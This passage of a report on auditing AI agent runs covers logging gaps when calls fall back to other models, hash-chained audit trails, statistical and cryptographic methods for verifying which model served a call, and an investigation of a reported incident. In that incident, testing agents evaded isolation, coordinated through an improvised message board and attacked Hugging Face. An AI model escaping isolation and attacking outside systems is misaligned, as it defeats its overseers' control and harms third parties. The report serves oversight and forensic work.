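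When a call goes straight to Opus 4.8, Fable 5 never handles it, so the content has no boundary between the two models for a fallback block to mark. Suppose a classifier blocks call 10 of a 50-call run and every later call goes straight to Opus 4.8. Opus 4.8 then answers 41 calls, but a search for fallback blocks finds one at most. Bricken and colleagues therefore recommend usage.iterations as the reliable check.

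The model field can also be misleading when a block interrupts a streamed answer. Fable 5 wrote the beginning and Opus 4.8 wrote the rest, but the field contains only Opus 4.8's name. OpenTelemetry's field for the served model holds a single name, so a harness that copies only the model field into it records the whole answer as Opus 4.8's. The operator has to save the complete response to keep a record of where the switch happened.

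The request's settings may not apply to the fallback model. An operator can give each fallback model its own output limit and speed, and can turn its reasoning off. A log that records only the request's settings would then show the wrong configuration for the fallback model's answer.

### The invented run in each log

Suppose the harness in the invented run records only the requested model, and the subagent writes a separate log without the main agent's trace identifier. The router, the providers and the database each keep a complete log of their own part.

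| Call | Harness log | Router log | Provider logs | Database log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Model A | A at P | P: answered | Databases listed |
| 2 | Model A | A at P | P: answered | Nothing |
| 3 | Model A, in the subagent's log only | A at P | P: answered | Nothing |
| 4 | Model A | A at P timed out; A at Q answered | P: one attempt, perhaps completed; Q: answered | Sizes read |
| 5 | Model A | A at Q refused; B at R answered | Q: rate limit; R: answered as Model B | Connections to clients_1 closed |
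| 6 | Model A | A at Q | Q: answered | clients_1 deleted |

The harness log lists Model A as the model for call 5, so Model B's mistaken note looks like Model A's. The company might then replace Model A and keep Model B on the fallback list. The entry would have been correct if the harness had copied the model name from the router's response, but the reason for the switch would still appear only in the router's log.

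The harness log omits the timed-out attempt in call 4 and the rate-limited one in call 5. The operator sees only two calls that took somewhat longer than usual. Provider P may have finished writing a response that never reached the router, and only P's log could show it. Some frameworks record such events. *EffGen* (2026) describes one that creates a separate span for every routing decision and retry, but it can't do this for an outside router's retries.

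The subagent's call is in a log, but nothing connects it to call 2, which started the subagent. If the company ran only one agent that night, the timestamps would be enough to match the two calls. If three copies of the agent each started a subagent at about the same moment, there would be 3! = 6 ways to pair the subagents with the calls that started them. The text of the prompts could show which pairing is right, but OpenTelemetry doesn't save it by default. The missing link matters because the subagent's answer was the evidence against deleting clients_1.

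### Other ways that records go missing

Tracing software often keeps only a sample of runs to save money. *Traccia* (2026) describes a toolkit that sets a default sampling rate when it starts. If a system keeps 10% of runs at random, it has no record of nine in ten incidents on average. Sampling individual calls at that rate would be much worse, because the system would keep all six calls of the invented run only once in a million runs.

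An operator who wants to keep every run in which the model switched has to hold all traces until the responses arrive, then discard those without a switch. Software that decides whether to keep a trace at the start of each call can't pick out these runs, because it doesn't yet know which model will answer. OpenTelemetry's list of fields for early sampling decisions includes the requested model but not the served one.

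Logging code can also miss events because of a simple mistake. *Bistable by Construction* (2026) describes a logger for Claude Code whose first release listened for an event called PostToolUse. Claude Code triggers this event only after a tool call succeeds and uses a different one for failures, so that release never recorded a failed command. In EffGen, if the OpenTelemetry library isn't installed, the agent runs normally but produces no spans. An investigator who finds no errors in a log should check that the logger could record them.

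Token counts can go missing in a similar way. *MAESTRO* (2026) notes that many agent frameworks expect usage figures in OpenAI's format and may fail to capture them from other providers. A framework may therefore lose the counts when a call moves to another company's model, even though separate counts for each model are one of the few signs of a switch.

Compaction can remove text that explains a later action. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) cites a test in which methods for shortening the history kept an average of 17% of the user's constraints. If the harness overwrites the full history with the shortened one, an investigator can't tell whether the agent ignored an instruction or no longer had it. Shah and Kathrotia recommend recording what each compaction dropped and keeping a pointer to the full transcript.

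Many logs omit the model's reasoning, including those made with Claude Code's hooks, which don't pass it on. Solozobov (2026), in *Property-Level Reconstructability of Agent Decisions*, compared trace formats from six vendors and found that reasoning was the only gap they all shared. The formats' completeness scores ranged from three to six of the seven properties he checked (42.9% to 85.7%). This is weak evidence, because he judged one demonstration example per format and no real runs. Investigators probably can't recover the reasoning afterwards. *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) argues that, in general, a program's reasoning can't be faithfully reconstructed from its saved states.

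### What studies of agent logs have found

*Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 90 studies and found that agent logs generally cover individual model and tool calls well. They record reasoning, permissions and links between agents less consistently. Most logging code runs inside the harness or framework. Software that monitors network traffic or system commands from outside can catch actions the harness misses, but often can't link them to the agent and step that caused them. Few systems combine internal logging with outside monitoring.

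*Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues, 2026) counts the fields in recorded runs from three security benchmarks. None of the three had real timestamps. Explicit approvals appeared in none of 6,899 runs in one benchmark, six of 483 in another and two of 571 in the last. The first benchmark could not have contained any, because the user sends only one message, at the start. In τ-bench, a benchmark that requires agents to ask before changing data, 52.5% of 1,980 runs contained the user's permission before the change. An approval field is therefore useful only if the agent stops to ask. These are test runs, and production logs may be better or worse.

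A log may clearly show that a run failed but not where the failure began. For *TelemetrySuffBench*, Zhu and Pu (2026) generated 216 artificial runs with planted faults and 96 without. The faults resembled the one in the invented run: an early step picked the wrong record, and later steps carried out that choice correctly. They then asked five language models to diagnose each run from different versions of its log.

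Given a version of the log limited to general OpenTelemetry fields, the models detected failures almost perfectly but found the step that caused them in at most 0.5% of cases. With the full log, they found it in 33.8% to 97.2% of cases, depending on the model. When Zhu and Pu removed only the content of the agent's decisions, every model's score fell to zero. Operators who opted in to recording content would have more information than the limited version provides, but those who kept the defaults might not.

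Shah and Kathrotia found a similar gap when they planted faults in 120 runs and compared OpenTelemetry-style spans with their own records, which track every transfer of information between the prompt, the history, the agent's memory and outside systems. The spans revealed the faulty step in 10.8% of runs, and the researchers' records revealed it in 98.3%. The difference would probably be smaller for ordinary failures, because they chose faults that their records were designed to catch, such as a lost label in the agent's memory.

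### A sufficient record for each call

A record is sufficient if an auditor can use it to establish what was requested, what answered and what followed, without guessing from other entries. For call 5 of the invented run, it might look like this:

| Field | Entry for call 5 |
|---|---|
| Identifiers of the run, the agent, the call and the step that started it | Run 17, main agent, call 5, started by the user's task |
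| Every attempt, with start time, end time and result | Q: rate limit; R: answered |
| Requested model and routing rules | Model A, with Model B as an allowed fallback |
| Served model, and who reported it | Model B, reported by the router |
| Provider and response identifiers | R, with identifiers from the router and from R |
| Settings sent, and settings reported back | No temperature sent; default unknown |
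| Complete request | Hash and location of the stored text |
| Complete response | Hash and location, including any markers of a switch and token counts for each model |
| Changes to the history | None by the harness; router unknown |
| Tool calls, with arguments, results and errors | Close connections to clients_1; succeeded |
| Permission | Allowed by a standing rule; nobody asked the user |
| Versions of the harness, its libraries and its settings | Version numbers and a hash of the settings file |

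With this record, the company would have learned from a single entry that Model B wrote the mistaken note. The entry for call 4 would contain the attempt at P, and the entry for call 3 would show that call 2 started it. The record still leaves out the provider's numerical precision and hidden instructions.

The word "unknown" matters in such a record because an empty temperature field could mean either that the harness sent no value or that the logging code failed to save it. *K-Dense BYOK* (2026), an open-source research assistant, handles a similar problem by marking any step whose record exceeded a size limit instead of silently cutting it short. It also labels connections between files as "declared" if the model merely asserted them, and never upgrades that label. An operator could use a similar label when only a router has reported which model was served.

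The research framework in *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (2026) already keeps a record close to this one. It saves the full request sent to the provider, every tool call, each change to the agent's memory and files, and both the requested model and the model the provider reports.

Other published designs focus more on actions than on models. Kekatos and colleagues propose a minimum of twelve fields for each event, including the time, tool, recipient and approval, but none for the model. Ojewale and colleagues propose a core record with one model identifier. An operator could complete every field in either design and still not distinguish the requested model from the served one.

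### What hash chains can prove

Even a complete log is weak evidence if someone could have edited it after the incident. Many audit-trail designs therefore link their entries in a hash chain. If rᵢ is the i-th entry and H is a hash function, the software stores with each entry the value

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, rᵢ)

so each hash depends on the current entry and on the previous hash. In Ojewale and colleagues' version, the chain starts from a fixed value, and a checking program recomputes every hash and reports the first mismatch.

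If an employee changes "Model B" to "Model A" in entry 5, the recomputed h₅ no longer matches the stored one. If the employee also replaces h₅, entry 6 fails the check, because the software computed h₆ from the old h₅. To hide the change, the employee has to recompute every later hash.

Anyone who can rewrite the whole file can easily rebuild its chain of entries. Shah and Kathrotia cite the Agent Flight Recorder, a system that takes about 48 microseconds to log an event. At that speed, rebuilding a chain of a million entries would take about 48 seconds. A digital signature prevents outsiders from doing this, but not an operator who holds the signing key.

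The stronger protection is to regularly give the latest hash to someone outside the operator's control. Ojewale and colleagues list this as an option, and the Agent Flight Recorder can publish its hashes on a public ledger. Any later change to the entries covered by that hash then produces a mismatch. Entries added since the last handover remain unprotected, so if the operator sends a hash every hour, the whole invented run could fit between two handovers.

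The auditor also needs an outside copy of the hash to detect entries missing from the end. Deleting the last ten entries of a plain chain leaves a shorter chain that passes every check. Ojewale and colleagues write that replaying the chain confirms that nobody has altered or truncated the log, but replaying can rule out truncation only if the auditor has an independent record of the chain's length or latest hash.

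A hash chain cannot show that an entry was true when the software wrote it, or that the log is complete. In the invented run, the harness wrongly recorded Model A for call 5, and a chain would preserve that error. The harness also never recorded the timed-out attempt at P, so the chain would link call 4 to call 5 without any mismatch.

Shah and Kathrotia state that their design doesn't protect against a compromised harness or an operator who can rewrite the store. They also leave open the problem of an agent acting through a channel that nobody logs. These limits are acceptable for a company debugging its own agent, but they exclude the case that would worry an outside investigator most, an operator with something to hide.

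Text from an attacker can also make an accurate log misleading. Kekatos and colleagues tested a check that flagged payments to accounts that had not appeared in the agent's account data. They planted one line that looked like an entry in that data, and the check accepted the attacker's account in 94% of the runs it had previously flagged. They eliminated the problem by trusting an account only if it appeared in the answer to a lookup the agent had actually made. Similarly, a harness should copy the served model's name from the response's model field, not from anything the model wrote.

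The best way to find omissions is to compare logs held by different parties. In the invented run, the harness log has six calls. Provider P logged four requests, Q three and R one, for a total of eight, which matches the router's count. A bill from R for Model B would reveal the switch even if the harness log omitted it. The parties could still agree to hide something, but that is harder than editing one file. Companies that don't want to share their logs can use what Ojewale and colleagues call signed pointers. Each company publishes a signed reference to a log entry, along with a few harmless details such as the model version, and keeps the rest private.

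### The costs of full logging

Recording identifiers and hashes takes little time or storage per run. In Shah and Kathrotia's test, seven of the eight types of record took a median of 12.5 to 22.1 microseconds each, and the record for a compaction took 81.6, whereas a model call usually takes seconds. The records averaged 524 bytes, so a run with a thousand of them needs about half a megabyte. A million such runs a day would need about half a terabyte.

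The full text takes up far more space, because each request repeats the history. If each of n calls adds k tokens, the requests contain a total of

k × n(n + 1) / 2

tokens. For 200 calls that each add 1,000 tokens, this is 20.1 million tokens, or about 80 megabytes at four bytes per token. Storing each new piece of text once and referring to it by its hash reduces the total to 200,000 tokens, or 0.8 megabytes. The software needs a new copy only when compaction rewrites the history. Agents that work from screenshots are more expensive. Shah and Kathrotia estimate that a thousand transfers with full screenshots take hundreds of megabytes to gigabytes.

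Privacy is a more serious obstacle to keeping complete transcripts than storage. They may contain customer records, private messages and passwords. EffGen removes passwords and access keys from its logs, and Traccia can mask personal data before it sends a log anywhere. But masking limits an investigation, because a masked request differs from the one the model received, and resending it could produce a different answer for that reason alone. An operator can avoid this by keeping a masked log for everyday use and an encrypted full copy that few people can open.

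Replacing sensitive text with a hash does not reliably hide it, because anyone who suspects that the hash stands for "clients_1" or "clients_2" can hash both and compare. Shah and Kathrotia suggest keyed hashes, which nobody can compute without a secret key.

They also recommend keeping full text outside the chain so that the operator can delete a customer's data without breaking the chain. The remaining hash is then useful only if someone else still has a copy of the text to check against it. If an agent saves a fact to its permanent memory, Shah and Kathrotia advise keeping the history behind that fact for as long as the memory exists, even after the run ends.

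Detailed logs can also be used to monitor employees and users. Ojewale and colleagues recommend recording metadata instead of raw text where possible, limiting who can read the logs, and logging that access too. Leaving out raw text matters little to an auditor who wants to know which model answered. The requested model, the served model, the provider, the attempts and the identifiers contain no customer text and take up a few hundred bytes per call, so neither privacy nor storage cost is a good reason to omit them.

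## Identifying the served model from outputs or proofs

A log usually records the served model as the provider or router reported it. An auditor who doubts the report can test the endpoint, the address that receives requests, by sending more requests. Alternatively, the auditor can use evidence attached to each call when the model answered it.

An endpoint may not serve the model it advertises. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (Zhang, Zhang and Qin, 2026) cites a study of "shadow APIs", services that resell access to well-known models, in which about 45.8% of endpoints failed a check of the model's identity. One endpoint advertised as GPT-5 appeared to be GLM-4-9B, a small open-weight model.

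### Comparing two sets of responses

To test an endpoint, the auditor collects responses from it and from a reference, which is a trusted copy of the claimed model. Responses vary even when they come from the same model, so the auditor checks whether the two sets differ by more than chance would explain. The null hypothesis is that both sets come from the same probability distribution, and the auditor flags the endpoint if the data would be very unlikely under that hypothesis. A test's false-alarm rate is its probability of flagging an honest endpoint, and its power is its probability of flagging a dishonest one.

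Gao, Liang and Guestrin framed the problem this way in *Model Equality Testing* (2024). Their test measures the similarity k of two responses by how many characters match, position by position, and then computes

MMD² = avg k(x, x′) + avg k(y, y′) − 2 × avg k(x, y)

where x and x′ are responses from the endpoint, and y and y′ are responses from the reference. If one model wrote everything, a pair from different sets is as similar on average as a pair from the same set, and the result is close to zero.

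Matching by position makes the test sensitive to trivial differences. In *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025) ran the test on a Mistral model hosted by Hugging Face, and it flagged the host in every trial. The host omitted the space at the start of each response, which shifted every later character. With the space restored, the test flagged the host in 21% of trials.

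Cai and colleagues (2025) pointed out a more serious difficulty in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, which is that a provider can use the cheaper model for only some requests. If it does so for 10% of them, averages over all responses barely change. According to Zhang and colleagues, Cai's group saw this as a reason to rely on trusted hardware instead.

### The rank-based uniformity test

The test by Gao and colleagues also sends the same prompt several times, which a dishonest provider could notice and treat specially. Zhu and colleagues designed a test that uses ordinary user prompts and sends each one only once:

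1. Send 100 different prompts to the endpoint.
2. Run the reference model 100 times on each prompt.
3. Score every response. At each position, rank all possible tokens by the reference model's probabilities, with its favourite at 1, then average the logarithms of the ranks of the tokens in the response.
4. For each prompt, find r, the share of reference responses that score lower than the endpoint's response, breaking ties at random.
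5. Check whether the 100 values of r are spread evenly between 0 and 1.

If the endpoint runs the claimed model, its response is one more draw from the same source and is equally likely to land anywhere among the other 100. A response that scores higher than 73 of them has r = 0.73. A different model tends to choose tokens that the reference ranks low, so its values of r bunch towards 1. The last step measures the unevenness with the Cramér–von Mises statistic,

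ω² = 1/(12n) + Σᵢ ((2i − 1)/(2n) − r₍ᵢ₎)²

where n is the number of prompts and r₍ᵢ₎ is the i-th smallest value of r. The fractions (2i − 1)/(2n) are the values that a perfectly even spread would produce. The auditor flags the endpoint if chance alone would give such a large ω² less than 5% of the time.

Zhu and colleagues varied the share of substituted responses from zero to 100% and averaged their test's power over that range. Hidden system prompts that disable a model's safety training were easy to detect, with an average power of at least 0.85. The average power was between 0.39 and 0.64 for 4-bit versions of three small models, and 0.05 for 8-bit versions of two of them, which is no better than the false-alarm rate. The test needs the model's weights, so outsiders can't use it on a closed model such as Claude.

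### How many queries an audit needs

IRIS, the test that Zhang and colleagues published in July 2026, doesn't need the model's weights. The auditor asks the endpoint for short random strings, such as a few digits. Language models are poor at producing randomness, and their outputs deviate from it in different ways. Before the test, the auditor collects such strings from a trusted endpoint and from likely substitutes, then trains a classifier to recognise a "tell", a response that the claimed model would rarely give.

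The auditor can then calculate in advance how many queries to send. The calculation uses four quantities:

- m, the number of queries
- ε, the share of calls that the substitute answers
- q, the tell rate, meaning the share of the substitute's responses that are tells
- δ, the risk of missing the substitution that the auditor will accept

Each query produces a tell with a probability of at least εq. The probability that m queries produce none is therefore at most (1 − εq)ᵐ, which is no more than e^(−εqm). Setting this equal to δ and solving for m gives

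m = ln(1/δ) / (εq)

Suppose a substitute answers 10% of calls, 20% of its responses are tells, and the auditor accepts a 5% risk of missing it. Then

m = ln(20) / (0.1 × 0.2) = 3.00 / 0.02 ≈ 150

If the substitute answered only 1% of calls, the auditor would need about 1,500 queries.

This formula assumes that the auditor flags the endpoint after a single tell, which works only if the claimed model almost never produces one. The false-alarm rate over 150 queries stays below 5% only if the claimed model produces a tell in at most one of every 3,000 responses. If it produced one in every 100, the auditor would flag an honest endpoint 78% of the time. The auditor would then have to compare the number of tells with the numbers expected, about 1.5 from an honest endpoint and 4.4 from the dishonest one. When two models' responses overlap heavily, the number of queries needed grows with 1/ε², so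 halving ε, the share of substituted calls, quadruples that number.

Zhang and colleagues tested IRIS on mixtures of real responses from 17 models. With 80 queries and 30% substitution, its false-alarm rate was 1.7% and its average power was 0.85. That average excludes 54 of the 272 model pairs because the two models were too hard to tell apart, often because they were closely related.

### Honest differences between hosts

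Zhang and colleagues also used IRIS to compare hosts serving the same open-weight model. It distinguished 14 of 15 pairs of hosts, which they attribute to quantization and low-level code. Buyers may well want to know about such differences, but they aren't evidence that anyone swapped the model. Outputs also differ for legitimate reasons because hosts set their own temperatures, system prompts and repetition penalties, usually without documenting them.

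An honest endpoint may therefore fail a comparison with any single reference. The auditor has to test the hypothesis that some legitimate configuration of the claimed model produced the responses, which statisticians call a composite null hypothesis. Allowing for every legitimate configuration makes a substitute model harder to detect.

API-TAIL, from October 2026, is the best attempt so far to deal with this. Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, start from the observation that a host's settings shift all of its responses somewhat, while a substitute adds a few responses that are very unusual. They score each response by how surprising the claimed model finds it:

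z = Σₜ (sₜ − Hₜ) / √(Σₜ σₜ²)

Here sₜ is the surprisal of token t, the negative logarithm of its probability. Hₜ and σₜ² are the mean and variance of the surprisal that the claimed model would produce at that point. A typical response has a z near 0, and a z above 3 is very unusual.

The auditor picks the temperature that brings the sum of the z-scores as close to zero as possible, which removes most of the shift caused by the host's settings. The auditor then counts the responses that still have a z-score above 3. The endpoint fails if this count exceeds a threshold. To set the threshold, the auditor runs the claimed model locally under 16 to 19 legitimate configurations and takes the least favourable one.

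API-TAIL had a false-alarm rate of at most 0.069 on 26 honest endpoints serving a Qwen or a Gemma model. To measure its power, the researchers mixed real responses into batches of 200 requests, with 10% substituted. The power was at least 0.69 in 13 of 16 settings, each a combination of claimed model, substitute and type of request. When the researchers recalibrated two older tests, by Gao and colleagues and by Zhu and colleagues, to tolerate the same configurations, neither detected 10% substitution at all. An API-TAIL audit costs less than 16 cents in API charges, but it also needs the model weights and a few minutes on a GPU.

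In all three failures, the substitute was the previous release of the claimed model. The power was 0.33 and 0.42 in two of those settings and zero in the third, where doubling the number of requests didn't help. This is a significant weakness because an older release of the same model is an obvious substitute.

The results also depend on whether the auditor's calibration covers every honest configuration. When Mei and colleagues left the penalty settings out of the calibration, the false-alarm rate for the Qwen developer's own endpoint rose to 26.9%. Even with the full calibration, the test raised a flag in 79% to 99% of audits of a host that openly adds its own system prompt.

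### From an endpoint to a single call

The probability that a flag is correct depends on how common substitution is. Suppose one endpoint in 20 substitutes 10% of its calls. For Qwen with ordinary user requests, API-TAIL's power against one copy of the previous release was 0.69, and its highest false-alarm rate was 0.002. At those rates, about 95% of flagged endpoints would be substituting calls. If the false-alarm rate were 0.069 with the same power, 34% would be.

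All of these tests judge an endpoint from many queries sent now, so even a correct result rarely establishes which model answered one call in the past. Suppose a test showed that 10% of calls to a host go to Model B. If the same was true on the night of the invented run, the probability that Model B answered call 5 is 10%, before the investigator considers other evidence. A test that finds no other model also proves little about that call, because a fallback caused by a brief rate limit would have ended long before the test began.

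An investigator could instead score the logged response. API-TAIL's z-score works on any saved response if the weights are public and the log contains the complete prompt, but a single score is weak evidence. In the setting with a power of 0.69, an endpoint failed if more than five of its 200 responses were unusual. That power implies an average of about seven unusual responses per batch, but the substitute had written about 20 of the 200, so roughly two-thirds of its responses looked normal. An agent run with hundreds of saved calls to one host might contain enough text for a useful test, but the six-call run does not.

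### Records checked by recomputation

The simplest evidence a provider can attach to a call is a signed receipt naming the served model. Song (2026) dismisses receipts in *FlashProve-Next* because they are statements by the party under suspicion. That objection is right if the provider is cheating, but a receipt would still stop a provider from changing its account of which model it served after an incident.

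A checker can learn more by recomputing the call. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier method for doing this, TOPLOC. While the model runs, the provider saves a short fingerprint of its activations, the intermediate numbers from which it computes the logits. The fingerprint contains the 128 largest values in the final hidden layer and their positions. The checker later runs the prompt and response through a trusted copy of the model and compares its activations with the fingerprint, allowing for small differences caused by rounding. This takes less computing time than generating the response, because the model can process all the tokens in parallel. The fingerprints typically take up 5 to 20 bytes per token.

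A matching fingerprint shows that someone ran the claimed model over the text, but not that the model wrote it. A provider could generate a response with another model, run the claimed model over it once, and save a matching fingerprint. Someone who changed "clients_2" to "clients_1" in a tool call could also run the claimed model over the edited text and save a fingerprint that matches.

Token-DiFR, one of two methods that Karvonen and colleagues introduce, checks the choice of each token. Many serving programs sample by adding a random number, multiplied by the temperature, to each logit and taking the token with the highest total. A checker who knows the seed can regenerate the same random numbers. Here is the earlier example of an unfamiliar database, at temperature 1:

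| Next word | Logit | Random number | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| check | 2 | 0.1 | 2.1 |
| ask | 1 | 1.3 | 2.3 |
| delete | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

The checker predicts "ask". If the log contains "check" instead, that token scores only 0.2 lower, which a rounding error might explain. If the log contains "delete", the gap is 2.1, far too large for a rounding error. The checker averages these gaps over many tokens.

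More than 98% of tokens from honest servers matched the checker's prediction exactly. Token-DiFR detected 4-bit quantization almost perfectly within 300 tokens, but subtler changes took 1,000 to 5,000. The provider only has to use the seed it is given. The other method, Activation-DiFR, compresses the activations into a smaller fingerprint than TOPLOC's and needed only two tokens to detect 4-bit quantization. An auditor could therefore use it to check a single short tool call, but like TOPLOC it can't show that the model generated the text.

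To decide how much numerical variation to tolerate, Karvonen and colleagues measured how much each model's results varied across several types of GPU and different software. For one model, results from a standard software library differed from the reference about as much as those from a server with a quantized cache. The auditor has to decide whether to accept a difference of that size as honest.

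The checker needs the weights and the complete prompt, and for Token-DiFR the seed as well. For a closed model, only the developer and anyone it authorises can check, and everyone else has to trust them. The provider also has to cooperate at the time of the call, because nobody can add a fingerprint or a seed afterwards. Open-weight hosts are easier to check, because an operator can send them requests at temperature 0, which needs no seed, and compare the answers with those from a local copy.

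### Attestation by trusted hardware

Some processors and AI chips support attestation, which lets a customer check what software they are running. The chip computes a hash of the software and the model, then signs it with a key built in by the manufacturer. The customer checks the signature and compares the hash with the expected one. To link the evidence to a particular call, the attested software must also sign the request and the response.

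Attestation shows that the expected model was loaded and that nobody had tampered with the software. It doesn't involve comparing outputs, so numerical variation doesn't matter, but it also can't show whether the approved software works properly. The vLLM server that lost most of Kimi K2's tool calls because of a template fault would have passed attestation.

The customer has to trust the chip's designer and manufacturer, including how they manage their keys. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a summary of a research meeting that FAR.AI and the Center for AI Safety held in May, warns that protection against sophisticated physical attacks is limited. According to noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, NVIDIA's description of the feature on its H100 chip excludes such attacks. This gap matters because the provider under suspicion has physical access to the chips.

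Attestation also restricts the choice of hardware. According to Song, it works only on particular GPUs and not on Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium chips. The workshop summary adds that current versions are typically impractical at scale for the most powerful models, whose weights take up several terabytes.

### Cryptographic proofs

A cryptographic proof removes the need to trust the provider or the chip maker. The provider first publishes a commitment, a short code that ties it to one specific set of model weights. For each response, it generates a proof that the committed model produces that response from the prompt. Anyone can check the proof on an ordinary processor without having the weights.

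Until recently, such proofs were far too slow. Karvonen and colleagues cite an estimate of 18 days to prove a 2,000-token response from a 13-billion-parameter model. In November 2026 Anthropic published FlashProve, a prototype built with collaborators at EPFL, MIT and StarkWare. It was tested on Llama 4 Maverick, an open-weight 400-billion-parameter model. Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026) reports that an earlier system took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens with the same model. FlashProve needs about nine seconds for the same number of tokens, at the speed given in Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026). *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) presented another system the same month.

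| | FlashProve | Sable |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Llama 4 Maverick | Qwen2.5-32B |
| Longest text proved | 1,024 tokens | 16,384 tokens |
| Tokens proved per second on one GPU | about 110 | about 44 |
| GPU time compared with ordinary processing | 72 to 94 times | 41 to 50 times |
| Size of one proof | 19 MB for 1,024 tokens | 135 MiB for 4,096 tokens |
| Time to check it | 17 to 21 seconds | 19 seconds |
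| Keeps the weights secret | Yes | No |

The baseline in FlashProve's GPU comparison is a widely used serving program, while the baseline in Sable's is Solberg's own software for the model it proves. Someone could work out a closed model's weights from about 20,000 of Sable's proofs, so Solberg recommends the current version of Sable for auditing open-weight models.

Both systems avoid numerical variation by proving a version of the model that uses only whole numbers, and this version doesn't always choose the same words as the original. Sable's version of Qwen2.5-32B picks the same most likely token as the standard model at 86.3% of positions. FlashProve's disagrees with the 16-bit model at 6.8% of positions in one set of texts and 9.4% in another, according to Solberg. If positions were independent, a 100-token reply would match in full less than once in 1,000 attempts, even at the 6.8%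 rate. Ticong, in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You*, reports that none of 192 replies from ordinary inference matched the whole-number model at every position. A provider using either system therefore has to serve customers the whole-number model.

An auditor also has to check how much of a response a proof covers. By default, FlashProve checks a single generated token, which would leave most of a tool call unproved. It can check every token, but that test is looser than checking that each token was the model's first choice. Sable proves every token, the random sampling and where the response stopped.

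Agents' long histories are a problem for both systems. At FlashProve's speed, proving every call in the earlier 200-call example, which has 20.1 million tokens, would take one GPU 51 hours, and the later calls would be far longer than either system's longest text. Proving only the disputed calls may be enough. The whole-number model always gives the same output for the same input and seed, so a provider that had kept the input and seed for call 5 could in principle prove that call weeks later.

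Such a proof shows that the committed model yields the response, but not that the provider used that model to answer the original call. This matters for short outputs such as the command in call 6, which Model B might also have given. A proof also helps only if someone checks it against the right commitment. In the invented run, provider R could have attached a valid proof that Model B yields the mistaken note, and the harness would have detected the switch only by checking the proof against Model A's commitment.

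In FlashProve-Next, Song instead tries to prove ordinary floating-point inference. The provider commits to a record of the whole computation, and the proof covers randomly chosen parts of it, allowing for rounding errors in each. If half the computation is wrong, the probability that 105 random samples all miss the fault is 2⁻¹⁰⁵. Song needs that many samples to keep a cheating provider's overall chance of success below 2⁻⁴⁰, assuming the provider could try 2⁶⁴ times. The proof uses three separate sets of samples, for a total of 315.

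The default settings accept a response even if just under half of the computation or tokens are wrong. They would catch a provider that sent whole requests to a cheaper model, which is probably the most common kind of cheating. They wouldn't catch someone who changed one database name, and Song lists such small alterations as outside the system's aims. A 10% limit requires 2,073 samples and about 6.6 times as much proving work, and would still miss a single changed word in a long response. The system is also at an early stage. One proof for a model with only 0.6 billion parameters took 450 seconds of GPU time.

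Other designs save time by checking samples. *Seal, Then Sample* proves only some of a model's layers. Its two authors work for TrueOpen, which plans to use the method commercially. The method in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) commits to a computation in 5.8 milliseconds and reveals part of it for checking. An older system takes 388 seconds to produce a full proof for the same 7-billion-parameter model. The faster method, however, relies on the statistical assumption that the checker can distinguish one model's internal values from another's.

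Anyone who relies on a cryptographic proof still has to trust the software that checks it. Anthropic proved mathematically that FlashProve's protocol is secure, but Help Net Security notes that the company doesn't promise that the paper, the formal protocol and the running code all agree. The fast proof checker has no formal guarantee, although it agreed with a slower, formally verified checker on every test proof.

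None of this is yet available to operators who buy calls to a closed model. According to Ticong, Anthropic describes FlashProve as an unmaintained research artifact and has announced no plans to add it to Claude. In noze's assessment, logs are still the best evidence companies can show an auditor today, but Amazon Bedrock does not log model calls by default.

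## What incident investigators could establish and what replays add

A July 2026 break-in is the best public test of how much investigators can reconstruct from agents' records. OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks, and had launched tens of thousands of agents that it meant to keep isolated from one another. About 1,200 of them exchanged messages anyway through an improvised message board, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI then gave access to three outside investigators, two from METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, and one from the AI safety group Redwood Research. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), describes what they found and how much they could not establish.

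The circumstances were unusually favourable for investigators. OpenAI was the developer, provider and operator, so one company held records that in a routed run would be spread across several. It also shared the agents' raw reasoning, which most logs omit.

### Reconstructing the Hugging Face attack

The investigators spent six days at OpenAI over three visits, and their account changed each time they received more data.

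| Visit | Transcripts available | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 30–31 July | About 80 at first, then about 285 | Too much doubt about the data for confident conclusions |
| 5–6 August | About 285 | Approximate times for individual actions; the transcripts turned out to cover only about 30% of the relevant activity |
| 15–16 August | About 1,300 | A chronology of the main projects, with the authors and readers of messages |

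OpenAI had chosen the first 285 transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion, a method that finds agents that did what the searcher already expected. For the third visit, OpenAI used a simpler rule, supplying two models' ExploitGym transcripts that contained the message board's location. Outsiders can more easily judge what such a rule would miss than what a hand-picked selection would.

The transcripts had approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions. OpenAI said it could not reconstruct the action times with the time and computing power available, so the investigators estimated them. In an incident with over a thousand agents, investigators often need the order of events to work out which agents influenced which. Wijk and colleagues could not explain why agents had ignored some early discoveries and adopted later ones, and they listed errors in their timestamps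 as one possible reason.

To estimate how much they were still missing, Wijk and colleagues drew 100 messages at random from the board and had an AI agent search the transcripts for the action that wrote each one. The agent found the exact action for 93 messages. For six others it found the likely author but not the action, usually because the transcript ended too early or because restarting the author's working environment had erased part of it. It found no author for the last one. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents in their set had produced well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board, and that the transcripts contained somewhat over 90% of it.

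Finding 93 of 100 sampled messages is compatible with a true share of anywhere from 86% to 97%. The test covered only the main message board, so it missed messages that agents exchanged elsewhere and any agent that never used the board. Few investigations put any number on their gaps, but an operator could do so by picking random entries from a provider's bill or a database log and looking for each one in the harness log.

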